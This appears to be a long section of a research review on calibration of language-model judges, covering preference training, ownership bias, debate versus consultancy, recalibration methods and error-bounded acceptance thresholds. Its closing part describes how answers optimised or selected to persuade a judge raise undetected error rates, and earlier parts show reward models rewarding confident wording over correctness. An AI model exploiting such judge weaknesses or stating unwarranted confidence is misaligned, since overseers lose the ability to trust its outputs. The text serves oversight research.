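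OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known early evidence that post-training worsens calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities that the base model gave to the answers A to D closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was much worse after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant and includes preference training.

Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good replies, and a version that also had preference training. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. The first two versions, which were trained with the logarithmic score, were better calibrated than the third.

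Newer models show a similar loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On average, post-training raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, even though accuracy rose by almost 4 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22. Post-training has several stages, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase came from training on preferences.

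Reward models' preferences can also affect the confidence a model states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics, a Llama model trained with the new reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower than one trained with the original, and was slightly more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of base and tuned models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and overconfidence fell.

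In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), human raters disliked hedging but showed no preference for emphatic certainty. A reward model also penalized hedging, giving hedged statements an average score of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for statements with emphatic expressions of certainty and 4.03 for plain statements. A model trained on such ratings would learn to omit expressions of uncertainty.

Some results count against this explanation, or at least a simple version of it. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 models, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it worsened calibration in two Qwen3 models. The studies used different questions and measures. For instance, Tao and colleagues computed token probability over the whole response. *Anthropomimetic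 Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that preference training worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved the calibration of stated percentages.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models also became more overconfident when their training rewards came from an automatic check of the answer rather than from human preferences. That fits the argument about rewards, since always giving the most likely answer is rewarded whether people or an automatic check does the scoring. But the models in that study already had an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics before this training, so this kind of training cannot be the whole explanation.

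Training that sharpens all of a judge's confidences uniformly can make it overconfident, but could not have caused GPT-4-Turbo's ranking problem in consultancy, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. Suppose training doubles the log-odds of every verdict, so that confidences of 60%, 70% and 80% become 69%, 84% and 94%. If the original confidences were calibrated, the new ones are all too high.

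The direct test is to have a base model and its tuned version judge the same transcripts. If the base model were equally overconfident, preference training could not be the main cause. Khan and colleagues had hoped to use a base model, but theirs always chose answer A. Researchers could also study the models' internal components. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small group of components that raised stated confidence whether or not the answer was right, and adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. All the models in that study were post-trained, so the same components may already exist in base models.

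### Confidence in the model's own text

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed a model a multiple-choice question, presented one of the four options as the answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. They did this for every option, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen.

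The three measures of confidence were the probability of the token "True", a stated percentage, and a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) were when the answer appeared in the model's own message.

| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +16 points | +10 points | +8 points |
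| Stated percentage | +18 | +18 | +11 |
| Words | +27 | +26 | +22 |

A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given a different one. The prompts' wording may have contributed, because one used the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer".

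Judging other models' text is closer to the second condition, in which the answer comes from the user. Confidence was lower in that condition but still far too high. The probabilities for the four options added up to between about 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, instead of 100%. Ownership therefore cannot be the only reason models accept answers too readily.

This cause matters more for text the judge wrote itself, such as an explanation and verdict it gives before stating its confidence. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote nothing before giving the token probabilities that Khan and colleagues measured, so this cause does not explain its overconfidence there. The experts in their main human trial were also copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge may have found their style unusually convincing. The ownership experiment did not test that, because it varied only who appeared to have given the answer.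 Replacing the consultant with a different model of equal skill would be a better test.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, provide some indirect evidence that ownership has an effect. They had three models answer ten science questions and estimate how many they had got right. In another version, the models only read the questions and estimated how many they could answer. Average ECE over nine sets of questions was lower when the models did not answer: 13 points instead of 18 for GPT-4o, 14 instead of 39 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 15 instead of 25 for Llama 3 70B. But part of this drop came from a general fall in confidence. On college biology, where Claude was right about 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 8 to 17 points because it became underconfident.

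*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that closely resembles judging. Eleven models read a passage, a question and an answer prepared in advance, and gave the probability that the answer was right. About 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average probability of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%. But the prompt told the models that they had written the answers, so Claude's result may be a poor guide to how it would judge someone else's answer. Repeating the test without that statement would show how much it affected the probabilities.

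A model's confidence may be more useful for spotting errors when it concerns the model's own work. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents in which one built an answer and the other audited it. Low token probabilities predicted serious reasoning errors better in the agent that built the answer (AUROC 0.80) than in the auditor (0.63), whose role is closer to a judge's.

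### Too little adjustment to difficulty

Models may also show the hard–easy effect, perhaps more strongly than people do. Xu and colleagues tested models on science questions at high-school, college and expert level, and compared the results with those of people in a 2008 experiment. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The comparison is loose because the 2008 questions were not available.

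Llama 3 70B's confidence may have fallen much less than its accuracy on harder questions. When it stated its confidence along with each answer, it was right on 90% of the high-school biology questions and had an ECE of 2 points. On expert chemistry, it was right 31% of the time and had an ECE of 51 points. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence in chemistry, its average confidence there was about 81%, only about 9 points lower than in biology, while its accuracy was 59 points lower.

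Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models were more confident when answering as an expert, but their accuracy was similar. A prompt that calls a judge an expert might therefore raise its confidence without improving its verdicts, though the study did not test judges.

Subjects differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues avoided this problem with a task called LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and current age and estimates the age at which they will die. The model then states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables, so they could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

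When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a real probability of 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two cases, while the real probability rose by 82. Over the whole study, which also included trivia, logic and reading questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

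The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For each point of added difficulty in a LifeEval question, overconfidence grew by an average of 0.73 points in the six chat models and 0.17 points in the five reasoning models. Claude 3 Haiku's overconfidence grew by almost a full point, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automatic check found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 had used them in 72% of its answers. But the check almost never found such evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and their overconfidence still grew by only 0.18 and 0.33 points.

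Tao and colleagues also found that reasoning helped, cutting the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. Nakkiran and colleagues' results are more mixed. With reasoning, tuned models were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems. They measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, so the pattern does not depend on models stating their confidence as a number.

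The best evidence that this happens in judges comes from Tian and colleagues' test, where most of the 14 models seem to have been about equally confident despite very different accuracies. But that test compared different judges on one set of questions. A better test would make some of the same transcripts harder, for example by removing the decisive quotation. If a judge's confidence fell as much as its accuracy and it was still overconfident, the cause would have to be something else.

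Even if confidence does not respond to difficulty, its high level still needs an explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes up most of the model's processing, so the model falls back on a typical confidence level. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points to training text, in which some numbers are far more common than others. Neither suggestion would explain high token probabilities when the judge only has to choose A or B.

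### Arguments taken as testimony

A judge can check an argument, or it can trust the speaker to know the answer. Trust is reasonable if the speaker is usually right, but a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose a consultant makes a convincing case 95% of the time when defending the right answer and 80% of the time when defending the wrong one. After reading a convincing case, a judge should give the consultant's answer a probability of

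0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

If the judge assumes that only 10% of wrong answers get a convincing defence, the same calculation gives 90%. So the judge can be overconfident by 36 points just by underestimating how easily an expert can argue for a wrong answer, even if it reads every sentence correctly.

The most relevant experiment is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. In consultancy, the model that wrote the solution argued for it. In debate, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so it could check the arguments itself.

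The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
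| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, could be chance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, could be chance | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points of macro-F1. In the other two pairings, the judge checked less when a critic was present and often just summarised the disagreement.

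Debate may have failed for a reason other than the lack of checking. In those two pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain from the critic. The gpt-oss judge checked far less often in debate without becoming less accurate. Five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and the figures on checking cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges did before accepting a wrong solution.

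On the programming problems, adding one-sided argument from a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening statement was enough to produce the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues recorded only verdicts, without probabilities, so the link to overconfidence is an inference. A judge might accept a wrong solution at 55% confidence, which would be an error but not a very overconfident one. To test the link, researchers could record confidence while telling the judge to check each claim before deciding. If it checked more but was just as confident in its wrong verdicts, treating arguments as testimony would not be the cause of its overconfidence. In the story debates, judges could check much less because the story's text was hidden.

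### Why the gap is larger in consultancy

Preference training alone does not explain why GPT-4-Turbo was more overconfident in consultancy than in debate, because the same trained model judged both. A tendency to favor its own verdict or reasoning does not explain it either, because GPT-4-Turbo had written neither when its confidence was measured. It had written the judge's questions in static consultancy, but its calibration was about the same when a person wrote them.

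The difference could arise because GPT-4-Turbo's confidence falls too little when questions are harder to judge. It was right much less often in consultancy, so similar confidence in both protocols would have left a larger gap between confidence and accuracy there. But this does not explain why its accuracy in consultancy was so low when people got 78% right.

If the judge treats arguments as testimony, that can explain both its low accuracy and its high confidence, as well as its tendency to side with the consultant. But in debate, a judge that trusts testimony should stay close to 50% when both experts are equally persuasive, and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in debate too. Preference training may have contributed by amplifying small differences. If it multiplied the log-odds by five, 60% confidence in one expert would become 88%. It could also amplify a slight preference for the first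 answer, which might explain some of the confident reversals when the answers were swapped.

Comparing the model's average confidence in the two protocols would help separate the explanations. If confidence was about the same in both, a failure to adjust to difficulty would be enough to explain the larger gap in consultancy. If confidence was higher in consultancy, reading only one side probably made the model more confident, as it did for people who read one side of a legal dispute in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's experiment.

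## Can an overconfident judge be corrected, or used selectively as it is?

If we know which of a judge's past verdicts were right, we can use them to correct its confidence in new ones. We can also leave its confidence uncorrected and look for a confidence threshold above which its verdicts are accurate enough to accept. Both approaches depend on new cases resembling the cases whose answers are known.

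### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration adjusts each confidence to better match how often the judge is right. Two common methods work on the log-odds of a confidence p, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T and converts the result back into a probability:

new confidence = σ(logit(p)/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

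A T above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%. **Platt scaling** uses two numbers, a and b:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here a is equivalent to 1/T, while b moves all the confidences up or down. Both methods set their parameters to the values that make the labelled outcomes most probable.

**Isotonic regression** replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, without assuming a formula for the relationship. The pool-adjacent-violators procedure merges adjacent levels where accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises.

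The table applies all three methods to the invented model judge, whose verdicts at 99% confidence were right 80% of the time.

| Method | 99% becomes | 90% becomes | 75% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% | 75% | 60% | 0.179 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 3.2 | 81% | 66% | 58% | 53% | 0.015 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.30, b = 0.05 | 80% | 67% | 59% | 54% | 0.014 |
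| Isotonic regression | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 0 |

Isotonic regression gets an ECE of zero because it is fitted and tested on the same 100 verdicts. The new value of 50% comes from only ten verdicts, five of them right, so it could easily be 15 points off for future verdicts on the same task. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it is less sensitive to such noise when labels are scarce.

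None of the methods changes the judge's selective accuracy, because they all keep its confidences in the same order.

Suppose the judge moves to a harder task, where the verdicts it gives with 99% confidence are right 60% of the time. Isotonic regression still turns 99% into 80%, so the judge is overconfident by 20 points on these verdicts, about as much as it was on the original task before the correction. If its accuracy at the other confidence levels has not changed, ECE rises from zero to 0.12. Without recalibration it would be 0.30, so the old correction still helps. On an easier task, where the 99% verdicts are right 99% of the time, the same correction would make a well-calibrated judge underconfident by 19 points on those verdicts.

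### Does a correction carry over to another task?

In an audit published in September 2026, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction for each judge on 24 labelled answers from one kind of task and tested it on 24 answers from another. The main analysis, with eight small judges, had 448 such combinations, and repeats with other judges and another model's answers brought the total to 1,176. The table shows results for the first 448, and its last column gives the share of combinations in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

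| Method | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
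| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Even with 16 labels from the new task, temperature scaling lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 only to 0.243. Giving every answer a probability of 50% would have lowered it to 0.25. Most of the benefit of temperature scaling therefore came from pulling extreme confidences toward the middle, and the corrected probabilities were barely more useful than a constant 50%.

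Platt scaling probably did worse across tasks because its intercept, b, can fit the share of right answers on the old task. In 20% of the fits the slope, a, fell almost to zero, so the correction gave nearly the same probability to every answer, whatever the judge's confidence. That probability is wrong if the new task has a different share of right answers. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it cannot carry the old task's share over to the new one.

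Corrections fitted on other tasks may harm better judges more. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 before correction, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made the score worse in 55% of combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of 0.232 before correction, and the same procedure worsened it by 0.052 on average. With 16 labels from the new task, Platt scaling improved Claude's score by 0.052 and never made it worse. These results cover only one strong model, tested on 40 answers per task.

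The difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one predicted these failures poorly. Across the 448 combinations, a larger difference went with a worse result from Platt scaling, but the correlation was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). It fell to 0.09 when the answers came from another model.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that accuracy cannot show whether a judge's probabilities are correct. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half 75%. On one task those probabilities are exactly right. On a new task, the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. On each task, half of the answers are right, but on the new one the probabilities are off by 50 points. Unlabelled answers from the new task cannot reveal this error either, because the judge gives the same mix of probabilities on both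 tasks.

One statistical test uses accuracy differences to reject bad corrections, but it detected only 13% of the bad ones in simulations with 1,024 labels per task. Someone who can label a few answers from the new task would do better to fit a new temperature.

### Using more than the judge's confidence

Recalibration gives all verdicts with the same original confidence the same adjusted confidence. Suppose the invented judge picked a much longer reply in 30 of its 60 verdicts at 99%, and was right in 20 of those 30 and in 28 of the other 30. Recalibration gives all 60 a confidence of 80%, although one half is 67% accurate and the other 93%. A method that also uses information about the case, such as reply length, could give the two halves different confidences.

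Radharapu and colleagues used a judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict was right, without changing the judge. They trained **linear probes**, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, to minimize the Brier score of these predictions. The activations came from the last token of the judge's response, usually in a middle layer. The training data came from a collection of about 23,000 pairs of replies, some with objectively correct answers and some with human preferences.

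The probes were compared with the judges' stated confidence and with agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The table gives ECE for two of the eight judges, Llama 70B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained for judging (J1). The probes were trained on pairs similar to those in the first test, but not on the other two benchmarks.

| Judge | Test | Stated | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
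| Llama 70B | Held-out pairs with a correct answer | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench (hard) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench (easier) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| J1-Llama-8B | Held-out pairs with a correct answer | 0.213 | 0.261 | 0.069 |
| J1-Llama-8B | JudgeBench (hard) | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| J1-Llama-8B | RewardBench (easier) | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |

The probes generalized well to JudgeBench but were underconfident on RewardBench, where the judges made fewer mistakes. The invented judge was similarly underconfident after moving to an easier task. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is preferable where a false acceptance would be harmful. This is reasonable, but it also leads to more unnecessary reviews.

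The probes improved ranking much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, Llama 70B's AUROC was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with stated confidence, both not far above chance. For J1-Llama-8B, the probe raised AUROC from 0.535 to 0.554. A user would get more accurate probabilities from these probes but still struggle to pick out the verdicts that need checking. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and a new version of the judge may need a new probe.

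Other judges are another source of information. Tian and colleagues, who measured the overconfidence of 14 judges on JudgeBench, gave the judges' verdicts, confidences and explanations to another model, the "fuser", along with the original question and answers. The fuser then produced its own verdict and confidence. For comparison, they also combined the verdicts by several kinds of voting, which ignore the explanations.

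| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 |
| Vote weighted by confidence and entropy | 81.7% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 44.1 |

The choice of fuser mattered more than whether to use one. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority in 46 of 350 cases and was right in 34 of those. GPT-4o overruled it in 118 cases and was right in six. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated when it judged alone. Tian and colleagues tried twelve fusers on the same 350 pairs, so the best result is probably slightly inflated. A user would need labelled cases to find out which fuser to trust. Voting gives a smaller improvement with less risk. Both methods require several model calls per case.

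*CaLLM*, from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), uses the content of the two replies and aims for **multicalibration**, or calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. For example, a judge that favours long replies is overconfident in the group of cases where it picked the longer one.

The method converts each of the two replies into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It subtracts one embedding from the other, compresses the difference into a few numbers, and appends the judge's stated confidence. Without needing a list of biases to look for, a program then searches labelled comparisons for groups in which the confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects it there.

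The experiments used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, and no prompt appeared in both the fitting and test data. The baselines were the judge's raw confidence and four methods that target particular biases, such as averaging over both answer orders or adjusting for length. The main measure was the largest calibration error in any group defined by position, length or model family. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 cases. It reduced the raw judge's error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for the other methods. Adding which reply was longer as an input halved the remaining length error on the largest dataset.

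CaLLM can also change a judge's verdicts. If a judge gives the longer reply a 60% chance of being preferred, but people preferred the longer reply in only 45% of such cases, the corrected probability is 45% and the verdict switches to the shorter reply. With CaLLM, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset.

Part of that gain may come from learning directly what people like rather than from correcting a judge, which the program can do with tens of thousands of human preferences and the embeddings of both replies. The gains were largest on the large datasets, which fits this explanation. But the labels don't explain the whole gain, because conventional recalibration methods that also used them had larger group errors in all 14 comparisons. The experiments fitted and tested CaLLM within each dataset, so they don't show whether its corrections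 work on other tasks.

### When to accept a verdict

Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict costs 10, while having a person review a verdict costs 1 and always gives the right answer. Accepting a verdict with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), so it is worth accepting only if p is above 90%. In general, the threshold is

1 − (cost of a review)/(cost of an error)

The invented judge's verdicts at 99% confidence seem to have an expected cost of only 0.10 each, so the user accepts them under the rule. Their real accuracy is 80%, so the expected cost is 2 each, twice the cost of a review. For all 60 verdicts, the user expects errors to cost 6, but they cost 120, while reviewing the verdicts would have cost 60. At these costs, a user with the corrected confidences would send every verdict to a person.

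If an error cost only 4, the threshold would be 75% and accepting the 60 verdicts would be right. The harm from overconfidence is therefore greatest when the threshold lies between the judge's confidence and its accuracy. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary reviews. The invented human judge was right in 28 of the 30 verdicts given with 85% confidence. With a 90% threshold, the user would spend 30 reviewing them, although the two errors would have cost only 20.

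A correction fitted on other tasks can lead to worse decisions about which answers to accept, even if it improves the Brier score. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the rule was to accept an answer if its estimated probability of being correct was at least 50%, and otherwise to abstain and take a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed so many probabilities below 50% that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

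### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A user who only has to decide which verdicts to accept doesn't need accurate probabilities. If verdicts above 98% confidence are right 90% of the time on labelled cases, the user can set the threshold at 98% for 90% accuracy. But a threshold may look good on a few hundred labelled cases by luck.

Jung and colleagues deal with this in *Trust or Escalate*, first posted in 2024. The user chooses a maximum error rate, say 10%, and the system works as follows:

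1. A cheap judge compares the replies in a few hundred labelled cases and gives each verdict a confidence. The system uses the simulated-annotator method, which averages the judge's probabilities over several prompts.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, the system counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.
3. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
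4. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays at or below 10%, and keeps the last threshold that passes.
5. On new cases, the cheap judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

The bound is the highest error rate that would still give so few errors with a reasonable probability. For k errors in n accepted verdicts, it is the largest R that satisfies

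P(k or fewer errors in n verdicts, if the error rate is R) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, 5% for a bound with 95% confidence. With no errors, the probability on the left is (1 − R)^n, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 60 accepted verdicts without an error, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The user has seen no errors in 60 verdicts, but a judge with an error rate of almost 5% would still achieve this one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore almost 5%. A single error among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7%, and lowering it below 1% would take 299 verdicts without an error. The invented model judge made 12 errors in its 60 most confident verdicts, which gives a bound of about 30%. With a 10% target, the system would accept none of its verdicts, however high their stated confidence.

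Jung and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using 500 labelled cases and δ = 10%, so the target should hold in at least 90% of splits. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

| Data and target | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | GPT-4-Turbo, accept at 90% confidence | 90% | 42% |
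| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4-Turbo, threshold without a bound | 58% | 48% |
| Summaries, 90% | Three judges, with the bound | 56% | 91% |
| Chat replies, 85% agreement with people | GPT-4-Turbo, accept at 85% confidence | 95% | 0.1% |
| Chat replies, 85% | GPT-4-Turbo, threshold without a bound | 61% | 54% |
| Chat replies, 85% | Three judges, with the bound | 63% | 91% |

Taking GPT-4-Turbo's confidence at face value almost never met the target on chat replies. Choosing the lowest threshold that worked on the labelled cases, without a bound, met it only about half the time. Adding the bound fixed this with little or no loss of coverage.

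On chat replies, GPT-4-Turbo handled only 17.5% of the accepted cases, but simulating five annotators made the system 2.8 times as expensive as running GPT-4-Turbo once on everything. With one simulated annotator, the system cost about a third less than GPT-4-Turbo and still covered 61% of cases.

The cases the system rejected also seem to have been harder for people. On chat replies, an average of 82% of human raters agreed with the majority on rejected cases, compared with 90% on accepted ones.

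### Looking for evidence before giving up

For some uncertain verdicts, more evidence would help more than a stronger judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. Its uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False", which is highest when they are equal. The system accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise leaves the case for a person.

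To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the judge with and without search on 1,000 labelled questions from each dataset. For every pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors, then calculated the same kind of upper bound with δ = 5%. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the bound at or below the target. The table shows the results, averaged over 100 splits, when Qwen3-8B judged answers from another copy of itself.

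| Questions | Target error | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Actual error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 28% | 63% | 8% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 5% | 74% | 18% |

A 20% error rate is lenient, though, and coverage fell sharply at stricter targets. At a 5% target, none of the 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset covered more than 21% of questions.

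The search results also explain less of the gain than the table suggests. In one control, the judge received the second prompt with no search results in it. On HotpotQA, with a 20% target, coverage still rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were there. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking again with a different prompt. (Simply asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage to only 7%.)

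The guarantee also has a gap, because the bound holds for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the system picks the best of a very large number of pairs after seeing the labels, and some will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and report a version that corrects for the search. With a 20% error target, the correction cuts coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They consider the correction far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts, and average error stayed below the target without it. But that average is over 100 splits, and some of them could have exceeded the target.

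### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. They also apply only to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the rate on one kind of question can be much higher than the target if it is lower on others.

The bound is no longer valid if the task changes. Suppose 60 verdicts at 99% confidence contained no errors, giving a bound of 4.9%, and the judge then moves to a task where such verdicts are right 60% of the time. The system will keep accepting them, but 40% will be wrong, and the judge's confidence will not show it. Badshah and colleagues say that a new task, a new judge or a new model writing the answers requires new labels.

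Milder changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, and the target was still met in more than 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months. Many of the pages had changed, but with the old thresholds, average error stayed below the target. Both tests used questions from the same source as before, so neither shows what would happen on a different task.

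The guarantee also covers only agreement with the human labels, because Jung and colleagues count a verdict as right when it matches people's preference. Suppose the judge agrees with the majority in 90% of accepted cases, and the majority is right in 85% of them. If the judge never disagrees with the majority when the majority is wrong, the judge is right in only 75% of accepted cases. For the chat replies, each label came from one person, so the target was agreement with a single rater.

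In Badshah and colleagues' main results, another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target on Natural Questions, coverage was 56% with these labels and zero when an answer had to match the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects some correct answers because of their wording, which makes the judge look worse than it is.

Optimisation against the judge is harder to guard against. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a judge confidently accepts 60% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Errors then make up 3% of the accepted answers:

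0.02/(0.02 + 0.60) = 3.2%

Now suppose a system writes 16 drafts of each answer and submits the one the judge scores highest. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one draft of a wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%. Nearly every right answer passes too, so the error rate among accepted answers is about 0.28/(0.28 + 1), or 22%, which is seven times as high as before with the same judge and threshold.

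The main human trial by Khan and colleagues selected arguments this way, and reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. Afrin and Shihab treat this as a separate problem because they kept the answers fixed. The main tests of the two systems with guarantees did not include answers selected to persuade the judge either.

New labels for the selected answers would restore the guarantee, probably with much lower coverage. But the answers keep changing during training, so the labels would soon be out of date. Someone would have to check a fresh random sample of accepted verdicts after each stage, and 60 checks without an error would again support an error bound of 4.9% for that stage. This works for mathematics or code, where a program can often do the checking. If people have to do it, answers that training has made persuasive to the judge may persuade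 them too.
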